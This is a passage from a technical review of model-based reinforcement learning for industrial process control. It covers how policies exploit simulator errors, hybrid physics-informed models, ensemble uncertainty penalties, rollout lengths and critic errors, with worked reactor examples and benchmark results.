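Real data improved the estimates even though there were fewer training days in total, but one real test day is too few to show the size of the improvement. Kubosawa and colleagues attribute the large advantage over direct inference to reinforcement learning, which tries many parameter values and learns their consequences. The policy probably also benefited from comparing the simulator's outputs with the plant's at every step and correcting its last estimate, feedback that the direct-inference network didn't have.

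A simulator that matches the plant's readings can still have the wrong parameters. Kubosawa and colleagues give the example of a steam meter whose zero point has shifted. The column then receives less heat than the meter indicates, which looks the same as a greater loss of heat to the air. Either explanation can reproduce the recorded temperatures, but only heat loss depends on the weather. A policy trained with the wrong explanation could therefore supply too little steam on a cold day.

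The method also gives less weight to sensors whose readings the simulator reproduces poorly, in case they are faulty. If one of six thermometers accounts for 90% of the squared mismatch and the others for 2% each, that thermometer gets only 2% of the total weight. But the thermometer may be right and the simulator wrong about that part of the column. The best evidence of an error that a policy could exploit would then have little effect on the estimates.

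In a later experiment, reported in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using Neural ODE Replicas of Dynamic Simulators* (2023), Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka tested an MPC controller on the real column but a reinforcement-learning policy only in the simulator, because they had few opportunities to use the plant. They reproduced the water spray in the simulator with heat-loss values estimated from the real run. The policy eventually restored the temperatures, but the purity of the bottom product stayed outside its acceptable range for a long time. They relate this to the gap between simulation and reality. However, the policy was tested in the same simulator it was trained in, so errors in the simulator's equations cannot explain the slow response. A more plausible cause is that the disturbance was unlike those in training.

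### A state adaptor for roasting

In *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025) correct the simulated states instead of the parameters. Their *state adaptor* aligns simulated states with real ones before the policy learns from them. They developed it for industrial roasting, where accurate simulators are hard to build and historical data may cover too few conditions.

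Liang and colleagues also changed how the algorithm estimates returns. Many algorithms add up a few simulated rewards and use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate all later ones, so the critic is trained partly on its own errors. Their method instead trains the critic on returns calculated from simulated rewards over a fixed number of steps. This can reduce errors that come from the critic, but the simulated rewards may still be wrong.

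In tests on a simulated roasting process, the complete method improved mean squared error by 1.96% on average and a second measure, labelled R, by 21.64%. These figures do not separate the adaptor's effect from that of the new return, or show how the adaptor would perform on a real furnace. An adaptor, like a correction added to a simulator's output, learns from the conditions in the data. Unless its design includes a mass balance, it could turn a physically possible state into an impossible one.

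### Better predictions or less exploitation?

In *A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model and its application*, researchers at the University of Utah trained a policy on a hybrid model of a stirred tank. In an *explicit* hybrid, the program calculates the learned part directly and passes the result to the physical equations. In their *implicit* version, the learned part and the equations depend on each other, so a solver repeats the calculation until the two agree. The implicit model had the lower modelling error.

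The policy trained on the hybrid model outperformed real-time optimisation, an established method that recalculates the best operating settings as conditions change. It did nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the simulated tank. Direct training took more than 60,000 interactions, while the hybrid model needed 6,000 historical data points. A policy trained directly on the tank has no model errors to exploit, so the small difference between the two policies suggests that exploitation did little harm in this task. But the hybrid structure may not be the reason, because a purely fitted model might have done as well with the same 6,000 points.

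Mayfrank, Velioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Koopman eNMPC*, made that kind of comparison on another simulated reactor. They treated the flows and the cooling as known and the reaction rate $R$ as unknown:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{(1-c)\,\rho}{V} - R, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{(T_f - T)\,\rho}{V} + R - F\alpha_c\,(T - T_c)$$

Here $c$ and $T$ are the scaled concentration and temperature, $\rho$ is the production rate, $V$ is the volume and $F$ is the coolant flow. $T_f$ and $T_c$ are the feed and coolant temperatures, and $\alpha_c$ is a heat-transfer coefficient. Adding the equations cancels $R$, so the known physics determines how $c + T$ changes even where there are no data. A network that obeyed both equations could not predict extra conversion without also predicting the heat that comes with it.

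The networks in this study obey the equations only approximately. Training penalises both errors on the plant data and violations of the equations at 2,000 sampled points within the operating range. A policy could still exploit violations between those points or outside the range.

Mayfrank and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning procedure to train two types of controller on ten physics-informed networks and ten plain ones, repeating each training run ten times. One type was an MPC controller with limits adjusted by reinforcement learning. Physics-informed networks improved its rewards between steps 200 and 500 on the simulated plant but made little difference after that. The other type, a neural-network policy, learned at similar speeds with both kinds of model. Towards the end of training, though, some of the policies trained on plain networks partly lost the ability to stay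 within their constraints.

The physics clearly improved predictions. In one training run of each kind, nine of the ten physics-informed networks predicted a week of operation very accurately after 500 plant steps. The plain networks were then about as inaccurate as the physics-informed ones had been after 20 steps. Mayfrank and colleagues attribute the better control to these better predictions. The late loss of constraint control could come from exploitation or from unstable learning. The researchers compared the controllers' rewards on the simulated plant, not how much each controller's return dropped between its training model and the plant.

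The experiment also had other protections against exploitation. Simulated runs lasted at most eight steps, and the program picked one of the ten networks at random for each step. The results therefore show how much physics helps when these protections are already in place, and it may help much more without them.

Hybrid models helped more in studies outside process control. In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an algorithm earned significantly higher returns on the harder simulated robot tasks when its model was physics-informed. In *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy trained on simulated runs from a physics-informed model did far better than one trained on runs from a model fitted only to data. But on a pendulum task, control based on the data-only model became as good as control based on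 the physics-informed model, even though the data-only model still predicted poorly. Prediction error is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a model's mistakes will worsen a policy's performance.

None of these studies separates the effect of hybrid structure on exploitation from its effect on prediction error. Researchers could do this by giving a purely fitted model enough extra data to match the hybrid's accuracy on held-out records, training the same kind of policy on each model, and comparing how much each policy's return falls when it moves from its model to the plant. If the hybrid's policy lost less, the difference would come from how the models behave in the states the policies reach, not from their accuracy on the records. Until someone does this, the strongest reason to expect less exploitation of hybrids is the mass balance, which rules out only gains that violate it.

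## Do model ensembles and uncertainty penalties stop exploitation?

An uncertainty penalty leaves the model's predictions unchanged but lowers the reward wherever they are doubtful, so training is less likely to steer the policy there. This often works when the estimated uncertainty rises with the model's error. It fails when the estimate stays low where the model is wrong, which can easily happen if the estimate comes from comparing the models in an ensemble and they all make the same mistake.

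### Disagreement and distance from the data

An *ensemble* is a set of models fitted to the same task. The members are usually neural networks that start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Where records are plentiful, they learn nearly the same thing. Where records are scarce, little prevents them from differing. If member $i$ of $N$ predicts $f_i$ and the average prediction is $\bar f$, the usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation

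$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i - \bar f\right)^2}.$$

Suppose four models of the one-setting reactor are accurate below 90 °C and predict hourly profits of 35, 38, 42 and 45 at 100 °C. The average is 40 and the standard deviation is 3.8. The plant actually loses 10 an hour there, so the average is wrong by 50, or 13 standard deviations. The standard deviation correctly indicates that predictions are less certain at 100 °C than at 88 °C, but it badly understates the error.

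A *Gaussian process* is a single statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction. It assumes that similar conditions have similar outcomes, and a function $k$, the *kernel*, specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. For a new condition $v$, the variance is

$$\sigma^2(v) = k(v,v) - k_*^{T}\,(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,k_*,$$

where $K$ holds the similarity between every pair of records, $k_*$ holds the similarity of $v$ to each record, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The first term is the uncertainty without any data, and the second is the amount that the records remove.

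For a single noise-free record at 90 °C and a common kernel, the table shows the standard deviation as a share of its value far from any data. The *length scale* is roughly the distance over which the outcome can change substantially.

| Temperature (°C) | Length scale 5 °C | Length scale 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 38% | 10% |
| 95 | 80% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 47% |

The measured outcomes affect the model's predictive variance only through the length scale and the noise level, which engineers normally fit to the records. In the one-setting reactor, profit follows a straight line below 90 °C, so fitting would tend to give a long length scale, and the model would be too confident at 100 °C.

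### Penalties and halting rules

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the uncertainty $s$ from the reward during training:

$$\tilde r(x,u) = r(x,u) - \lambda\,s(x,u)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. In the model of the one-setting reactor, profit rises by 2 for each extra degree. A penalty of 3 per degree above 90 °C outweighs this gain, so the policy stops at 90 °C and earns 20 on the plant. With a penalty of 1 per degree, the model's profit after the penalty still rises with temperature, so the policy goes to 100 °C and loses 10 on the plant.

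No constant penalty per degree would lead training to the plant's best temperature, 92 °C, but a penalty of $c\,(T-90)^2$ can, because it starts small and grows. The true error is $0.5\,(T-90)^2$, so the penalty matches it exactly when $c = 0.5$.

| $c$ | Temperature chosen (°C) | Profit on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5 | 20.9 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 17.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | −10 |

Making the penalty four times too large costs about 1 unit of profit, whereas making it five times too small costs 32.

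Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an ideal version of the method, in which $\lambda s$ is always large enough to cover the effect of the model's error on the return. The penalised return of a policy then never exceeds its return on the plant. Let $J(\pi)$ be the plant return of policy $\pi$, and $S(\pi)$ the total uncertainty along its rollouts in the model. The policy $\hat\pi$ that training finds satisfies

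$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,S(\pi)$$

for every $\pi$. The uncertainty counts twice because the model may underrate $\pi$ by up to $\lambda S(\pi)$, and the penalty then takes off the same amount again. The model learned from the operators' own data, so $S$ should be small for their way of running the plant, and the new policy should do about as well as they did or better.

The ideal penalty can be very severe. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theory sets $\lambda$ at 99 if $s$ is the share of next-state probability that the model puts in the wrong place. An error of 1% would then reduce the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the entire maximum. In practice Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by hand, because they have no guaranteed upper bound on $s$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in methods of this type as ensemble disagreement,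 but in the original method each network predicts a variance as well as a mean, and the penalty is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a halting rule instead. It trains four models and finds the largest gap between any two of their predictions. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the simulated run moves to a halt state and receives a large negative reward at every step from then on. In the four-model example above, the largest gap at 100 °C is 10, so a threshold of 5 would rule that temperature out. If the gap first reached the threshold at 95 °C, the policy would run there and earn 17.5. Predicted profit keeps rising up to the threshold, so training takes the policy to the edge of the permitted region, where the allowed predictions are least certain.

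Some later versions of these rules could backfire on a plant whose rewards are negative, such as PC-Gym's cooled reactor. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces ensemble disagreement with a different detector and gives zero reward after a halt, so a policy could avoid further negative rewards by ending a run early. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) plan with a penalty on disagreement among several estimates of future return. They multiply the spread by the average estimate so that a single weight of 0.01 suits all their simulated tasks. If the average is negative, the printed formula turns the penalty into a bonus for disagreement.

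### Benchmarks on simulated robots

Yu and colleagues used recorded data from simulated robots to train policies with and without uncertainty penalties. They tested the policies in the original simulation, which stood in for the plant, and the table gives average returns over six training runs.

| Task | No penalty | Penalty on predicted standard deviation | Penalty on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
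| Two-legged runner, same task as the data | 6,409 | 6,406 | 6,449 |
| Walker, same task as the data | 1,421 | 1,916 | 1,924 |
| Two-legged runner, must also jump | −981 | 4,017 | 3,577 |
| Four-legged robot, must run at 30° to the recorded direction | 19 | 2,531 | 2,256 |

The penalty made little difference to the runner on its familiar task but was essential when the policy had to do something new. On the jumping task, a policy trained with a penalty based on the model's true error scored 3,819, between the scores for the two estimated penalties, so the estimates were good enough there. With this method, the four-legged robot could learn to run at 45° to the recorded direction, but not at 60° or 90°.

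The penalty method did worse on narrow data from a single half-trained policy. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, it scored 18 on the walker task, compared with 81 for a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Yu and colleagues suspect the model could not generalise from such uniform actions. The halting rule scored 78 on the same data, so a method that relies on an ensemble can still do well on narrow data.

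Kidambi and colleagues also compared returns in the model and in the original simulation throughout training, which is a direct check for exploitation. With the halting rule, the return in the model closely tracked the return in the simulation and never substantially exceeded it. Without the rule, policies improved at first, but on three of the four robots performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. It is less clear which part of the method produced the good results, because *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the published code had no halt state and used a penalty that appeared to differ significantly from the one Kidambi and colleagues described.

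An uncertainty penalty that prevents most exploitation may still leave a policy unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tested such a penalty on control from camera images. Without it, the policy learned nothing useful because training overestimated its returns. With it, the policy could do the task but performed poorly in the hardest setting. The paper concluded that a soft penalty was insufficient for safety.

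### The right order but the wrong size

An ensemble can rank its errors correctly and still give a penalty that is much too small. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published simulator of a four-legged robot whose designers use the spread of five models as a penalty. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the ensemble. If the errors were normally distributed, a spread of the right size would give 68%, and the measured 4.6% would mean the spread was about 17 times too small.

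Part of the cause is that the software gives all five members the same average prediction to continue from at every step, so their differences cannot build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share rose from 4.6% to 33%. Raising $\lambda$ is not an easy fix, because the shortfall grew with the length of the run. A value suited to short predictions would be too small for long ones. Singh trained no policy and used data from one robot, so the effect on control is unknown.

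*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) distinguishes simulated runs that draw a new ensemble member at every step from runs that keep one member throughout. Suppose each member has a constant temperature error of about $e$ per step, equally likely to be positive or negative, and these errors add up. After 60 steps, a run that switches members at random will typically be off by about $8e$, because many of the errors cancel, while a run that keeps one member will be off by about $60e$. A real plant differs from its model in a consistent way, so keeping one member tests the policy more realistically.

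Engineers can also use measured errors to correct the scale of an ensemble's uncertainty estimates. *UNIQ* (2026) takes a favourable view of ensembles, citing evidence that disagreement is low on familiar data and high elsewhere. But it notes that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, so it adjusts the scale by *conformal calibration*, which uses errors on held-out data. Singh tried a simpler correction, with one factor for each prediction length. On the published simulator, this restored the correct share of errors within one standard deviation but not within two, so the largest errors, which matter most near a safety limit, were still more frequent than predicted. Any such correction also needs data from conditions like those the new policy will visit. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that inaccurate uncertainty estimates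 often lead to worse policies, even though uncertainty and error usually correlate strongly outside the data.

### Lutein from microalgae

Mowbray and colleagues applied an uncertainty penalty to a batch process in which microalgae produce lutein, a pigment. The "plant" was a simulation with one equation each for biomass, nitrate and lutein. The policy set the nitrate feed and the light intensity once a day for six days. The objective mainly rewarded lutein at the end of the batch, with small deductions for leftover nitrate and for changing the settings. Six parameters of the simulation varied at random, as did the starting concentrations of biomass and nitrate. The paper calls this 5% uncertainty. Each parameter's standard deviation was 2.5% of its mean, so 5% corresponds to two standard deviations.

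The process had three constraints: a maximum for biomass, a minimum for nitrate and a maximum ratio of lutein to biomass. The aim was to satisfy all of them throughout the batch in 99.9% of runs. (As printed, the nitrate formula allows any concentration from zero upwards, which is probably a misprint.)

Mowbray and colleagues fitted separate Gaussian processes to the concentrations of biomass, nitrate and lutein, using data from 32 simulated batches whose settings covered the permitted range evenly. In predictions of a complete batch left out of the fit, the average error was 2.5% for biomass, 4.3% for nitrate and 2.2% for lutein. During the controller's training, the program drew each next state at random from the predicted distribution, then treated it as an additional data point for the rest of the run. This kept the simulated process consistent within each run, much as using the same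 ensemble member throughout would.

The reward at each step had three parts:

$$R_t - \sum_{j=1}^{3} \zeta_j\,\sigma_j^2 - \kappa\,\big\|\max(0,\; g + \varepsilon)\big\|$$

$R_t$ is the ordinary reward. The second term penalises the variance $\sigma_j^2$ of each predicted concentration. Its weight $\zeta_j$ is 300 divided by the variance of that concentration in the data. If the model's variance for one concentration is 1% of the variance in the data, the penalty for that step is 3 points, which is large compared with a total of about 15 for a good batch. In the third term, $g$ is the amount by which the state exceeds each limit, $\varepsilon$ is the back-off and $\kappa$ is 34.

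The back-offs also came from the Gaussian process. Mowbray and colleagues started from an inequality that holds for any probability distribution. For a 99.9% target shared among three constraints, it gives a back-off of about 55 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 for a normal distribution. They therefore multiplied each back-off by a factor between 0 and 1 and used an automatic search to find factors that gave a good objective value while meeting the safety target. The search measured violations in the Gaussian-process model, so the back-offs, like the penalty, depended on that model's uncertainty being realistic.

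| Controller | Tested on | Objective (mean ± standard deviation) | Runs that met all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Gaussian-process model | 15.29 ± 0.11 | 100% |
| Learned policy | Simulated plant | 15.23 ± 0.10 | 100% |
| Four fixed, optimised profiles | Simulated plant | 16.61 to 16.68 (± about 0.25) | 4.8% to 6.8% |
| NMPC | Simulated plant | 11.58 ± 4.07 | 14.8% |

The learned policy's objective was only 0.4% lower on the simulated plant than in the model, so it can have gained very little from the model's errors. It violated no constraint in 500 runs on either. This is strong evidence of a low violation rate, but a rate of up to about 0.6% is still plausible, and the target was 0.1%. Achieving this safety reduced the objective to about 8% below that of the fixed profiles.

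The comparison with the other controllers provides little evidence about exploitation. The fixed profiles and NMPC used the simulated plant's own equations with average parameter values, so they modelled the plant's average behaviour better than the Gaussian process did. But they ignored random variation, and their plans ran right up to the limits, where even small disturbances cause violations. NMPC also often failed to find a solution that satisfied the constraints, which Mowbray and colleagues give as the main reason for its low objective. They acknowledge that more advanced forms of MPC account for uncertainty.

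The main text reports no policy trained with the same back-offs but without the variance penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. There may have been little model error to exploit, because the 32 batches covered the whole range of both settings, which plant records rarely do. A more demanding test would use batches that all follow nearly the same recipe, train policies with and without the penalty, and compare how much performance each loses on the simulated plant.

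### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models. Let $f$ be the correct value, $b$ an error common to all the members, and $e_i$ the error particular to member $i$:

$$f_i = f + b + e_i, \qquad f_i - \bar f = e_i - \bar e$$

The shared error $b$ cancels when the program compares each member with the average, so the spread doesn't measure it. Adding members reduces the effect of the individual errors but not of the shared one. If $b$ and every $e_i$ are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 1.41 for a single model, 1.12 for the average of four models, and 1.00 for the average of 100.

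Training with an uncertainty penalty also favours errors that all the models in the ensemble share. The penalty discourages actions on which the models disagree, but the policy still learns to choose actions with high predicted returns. An action that every model overrates by the same amount has a high predicted return and receives no penalty.

Ensemble members often make the same errors because they are trained on the same data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains 128 networks on one data set and keeps those that best predict held-out records from the same set. If the data are misleading, this selects the networks that best learned the misleading pattern. *IADD-TR* (2026) criticises ensembles in general because they can still learn false relationships when an outside influence affects both the actions and the outcomes. In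 the phosphate example, every model fitted to the doses and phosphate readings alone would learn the wrong sign for the effect of dosing. Their predictions would agree, so the penalty would not stop a policy from ending the dosing.

Ensemble members can also share a structure that rules out the right answer. If every model of the one-setting reactor is a straight line, they all predict a profit of 40 at 100 °C, so the spread is zero and the policy chooses that temperature and loses 10. The five networks in the simulator that Singh tested share most of their layers, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the information those layers pass on. The same limit applies when engineers vary the parameters of a simulator that omits a reaction. Bloor and colleagues' survey of process applications distinguishes uncertainty within a known model structure from uncertainty about whether the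 structure is right.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured the effect of a shared blind spot. They trained three models to predict, from images, how a simulated robot moves a block across a table. They then changed the simulation partway through a run and compared the models' next-step predictions with their predictions for the same run without the change.

| Change | Error relative to the unchanged run | Disagreement relative to the unchanged run |
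|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| More friction between robot and block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove to the block, at that step | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement among the models fell by about a quarter. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal runs, went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to how the models used past images. Their predictions drew on the block's position but not on how it had responded to the robot's last push, which is where a change in friction would show. The researchers expect that more varied starting weights wouldn't help, because none of the models would use the missing information.

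A cooling coil that fouls after engineers fit the models could cause the same problem. The ensemble members would all have learned the clean coil's response, and the temperatures and flows they receive might look ordinary. It is unclear how often this happens in plant models, because Khan and Šiljak studied models that work from images, while plant models usually take direct measurements of temperature and flow.

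Ensembles are better at detecting an error if at least one member does not share it. For the one-setting reactor, engineers could take several models fitted to the records and add one that includes a possible side reaction. Its predictions would diverge from the others above 90 °C, so the penalty would rise there. But someone has to suspect the reaction first, which is harder than training another network.

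Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that penalties gain robustness by giving up exploration and generalisation, and they propose repairing the model instead. In their method, people compare simulated outcomes selected from where the model is most uncertain. The method is meant to correct obvious mistakes, not errors in subtle physics such as thermodynamics. It could also miss an error that the models share, because it would be unlikely to select predictions on which they agree.

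Plant measurements can reveal an error that every model shares if they are taken under conditions where the error matters. At 92 °C, the straight-line models of the one-setting reactor all predict an hourly profit of 24, but the plant would earn 22. A short trial at that temperature would expose the side reaction, and the plant would still earn more than the 16 it earned at the old setting of 88 °C.

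## How much do short rollouts help, and what do they cost?

Stopping a simulated run early gives the model's errors less time to grow. If a temperature prediction starts 0.1 K too low and the error grows by 10% a step, the error reaches 0.26 K after 10 steps and nearly 12 K after 50. But something other than the model must then estimate the rewards after the cut-off, and that estimate can also be wrong.

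How much a short rollout helps depends on the plant. In a well-cooled reactor, where deviations might shrink by 10% a step, most of the error builds up early, so stopping after 10 steps instead of 50 reduces the error by only about a third.

### Branching from recorded states

An ordinary rollout starts where a real run starts, so the model has to simulate 40 steps before the policy can practise on step 41. Janner and colleagues avoid this with *branched rollouts*, which start from states recorded at any point in a run. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats four operations:

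1. Fit an ensemble of models to all the real data collected so far.
2. Run the current policy on the real system and add the results to the data.
3. Pick many recorded states at random and simulate $k$ steps from each, using the current policy.
4. Use the simulated steps to update the policy and the critic, the network that estimates future returns.

Sutton's 1990 Dyna algorithm was a forerunner that used $k=1$. In Janner and colleagues' tests, the "real system" was itself a robot simulation. On the hopping robot, raising $k$ from 1 to 15 during training gave the best results, but keeping it at 1 retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, even though the model was still reasonably accurate at that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Across all the robots, returns in the model tended to be lower than the actual returns, whereas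 exploitation would make them higher.

The theory behind the method weighs two sources of error. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest share of action probability that differs between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the share of next-state probability that the model misplaces under the new policy, averaged over states at each step and taken at the worst step. For rewards of at most 1, the bound simplifies to

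$$J \ge J_{\text{branch}} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right],$$

where $J$ is the new policy's return on the plant. $J_{\text{branch}}$ is the return from following the old policy on the plant and then the new one in the model for $k$ steps. Longer rollouts reduce the first term in the brackets and increase the second. Adding a step to a $k$-step rollout improves the bound only if $\epsilon_m < \gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$. If the policy has changed by 10%, the model's error is 5% and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the best length is 69 steps. If the model's error is larger than the change in policy, the best length is zero.

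At 69 steps, this formula still allows a shortfall of about 1,700, although the largest possible return is 100. It can help engineers compare rollout lengths, but it guarantees nothing about the plant. It also requires the model's error under the new policy, which engineers cannot measure before running that policy. Janner and colleagues' other version uses only the error on the old data, and the best rollout length under that version is always zero.

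### A safe planning horizon

A different way to limit the damage is to make the policy care less about distant rewards. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask how far ahead a policy can plan before the model can seriously misrank two policies. They count a reversal only if the model prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the plant prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the next-state probability, no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

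$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives $(2+\sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. Quartering the model's error extends the horizon only to 21 steps. The result builds on the sharper form of the simulation lemma. Any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same error.

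The theorem limits the discount factor, not the rollout length. A method with five-step rollouts and a discount factor of 0.99 still has an effective horizon of 100 steps, because the critic estimates the later rewards. Keeping to an 11-step horizon would make the policy short-sighted, because a reward 60 steps away would count for only 0.3% of its value. Like the simulation lemma, the theorem treats any prediction error by a deterministic simulator, however small, as the largest possible error. The guaranteed horizon then shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$ steps.

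### Errors at the edge of reach

When training uses a whole rollout to estimate a return, it adds up the $k$ simulated rewards and the critic's estimate $Q$ for everything afterwards:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_j + \gamma^k\,Q(x_k,u_k).$$

If the reward is 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the full return is 100. A five-step rollout provides 4.9 of this and the critic provides the other 95.1, so almost all of any error in the critic's estimate carries over to the estimated return.

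Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identified states where training never corrects the critic's errors. Suppose a reactor's records cover 300 to 320 K and the temperature can rise by at most 1 K per step. In five-step rollouts from recorded states, temperatures above 324 K can occur only as the final state. Training uses the critic's value estimates for these *edge-of-reach* states to update its estimates for earlier states, but it never simulates an action from an edge-of-reach state, so it never updates the estimates there. If the critic overestimates the value of 325 K, the policy learns to heat the reactor towards that temperature, even if the model predicts every temperature correctly.

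To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the exact simulation. They tested an existing method that penalises uncertainty and their new method, which trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate. The table gives scores for policies trained on data from half-trained robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Simulated robot | Uncertainty penalty, learned model | Uncertainty penalty, exact model | Lowest critic, learned model | Lowest critic, exact model |
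|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopping | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walking | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

An exact model has no uncertainty to penalise, so the penalty fell to zero and the critic's errors dominated. In a simple two-dimensional task, correcting the critic at just 0.4% of states restored good performance. Uncertainty penalties may therefore succeed partly because they keep policies away from edge-of-reach states, where the models also tend to be uncertain.

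When a policy performs worse than expected on the plant, the critic may be at fault rather than the model. In one of Sims and colleagues' tests, the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, but the critic's estimates grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million could have justified them. Comparing simulated rewards with the critic's estimates can help distinguish critic errors from model errors. Sims and colleagues note, however, that the models in these benchmarks are highly accurate. A plant model may have large errors, and using several critics would not correct them.

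### Better models and longer rollouts

Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022), in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, also used an exact model, but to test how much greater accuracy could improve learning. Their policies kept collecting data from the simulated robots, and the model was used only to improve the critic's targets. With the exact model, lengthening rollouts to 5 or 10 steps clearly sped up learning on most tasks, but extending them to 20 or 30 added little. With a learned model, rollouts longer than 3 to 5 steps slowed learning on most tasks, and at 30 steps the running robot failed to learn its task. Accuracy therefore helps, but with diminishing returns. The exact model probably did no harm here because new data kept correcting the critic, whereas Sims and colleagues used fixed records.

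With fixed records, long rollouts can be safer than short ones if they stop when the model becomes too uncertain. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* continues each rollout until disagreement in the ensemble exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the records. In most tasks, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The average score on 12 robot data sets was 80.1, but it fell to 22.5 when rollouts were cut short by a stricter limit, which 10% of the recorded steps would have exceeded. The drop again came from the critic's overestimates, because the method has no uncertainty penalty to limit them.

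This probably would not work as well with plant records. The method was among the best on only 3 of 15 data sets of medium quality and narrow coverage, the kind that plant records most resemble. The researchers also tuned two settings for each data set by testing policies in the true simulation, and engineers cannot freely test policies on a plant.

Using two rollout lengths may also work better than compromising on one. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) first simulates 20 steps to reach states that the current policy would visit, then uses separate five-step rollouts to estimate returns. The second rollouts are short because policy updates calculated through many simulated steps are noisy.

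### Slow plants

Many plants have *dead time*, a delay between an action and its first visible effect. If the dead time is 20 minutes and the controller acts once a minute, a five-step rollout ends 15 minutes before the first action has any visible effect. A slow response causes the same problem even without dead time. In the earlier phosphate example, only about a twentieth of an extra dose's effect appears in the first five minutes. The rollout includes the cost of the salt but almost none of the benefit, so the critic's value estimate has to account for the rest. The critic also needs recent actions as inputs, because two tanks with identical readings will behave differently if only one has just received a dose.

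MPC gives a sense of the horizons involved. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, the NMPC controller for a chemical batch process looked 15 minutes ahead, in 30 steps of 30 seconds. Five of those steps would cover only two and a half minutes.

Learned models of real plants may not stay realistic for long enough to cover such delays. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, fitted models to readings taken every second at a water-treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. The rollouts of two neural networks tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps, less than two minutes. Another model looked up similar moments in the records and repeated what happened next. It produced realistic membrane pressures for 30,000 steps, over eight hours, but was less accurate for other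 sensors. These models predicted readings without taking actions into account, so the test does not show how well they would train a policy.

Longer time steps would let a short rollout cover more of the delay, but the policy would then respond to disturbances less often. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) proposes predicting the result of several actions in a single calculation, so ten calculations can cover 100 steps. *MAC-v2* (2026) applies this idea to simulated tasks observed through images. Performance on a puzzle improved as rollouts grew from 10 to 100 steps, while two other methods gained much less from longer horizons.

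Predicting fewer variables also helps. In *Counter-Dyna*, Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026) trained heating controllers on short branched rollouts. Their model predicted only room temperatures and rewards, and they took weather and electricity prices from the records. The policies needed five weeks of data from a detailed building simulation, which stood in for the plant, compared with 6 to 12 months in earlier work. A wastewater model could also take rainfall and incoming load from the records, since dosing does not affect them.

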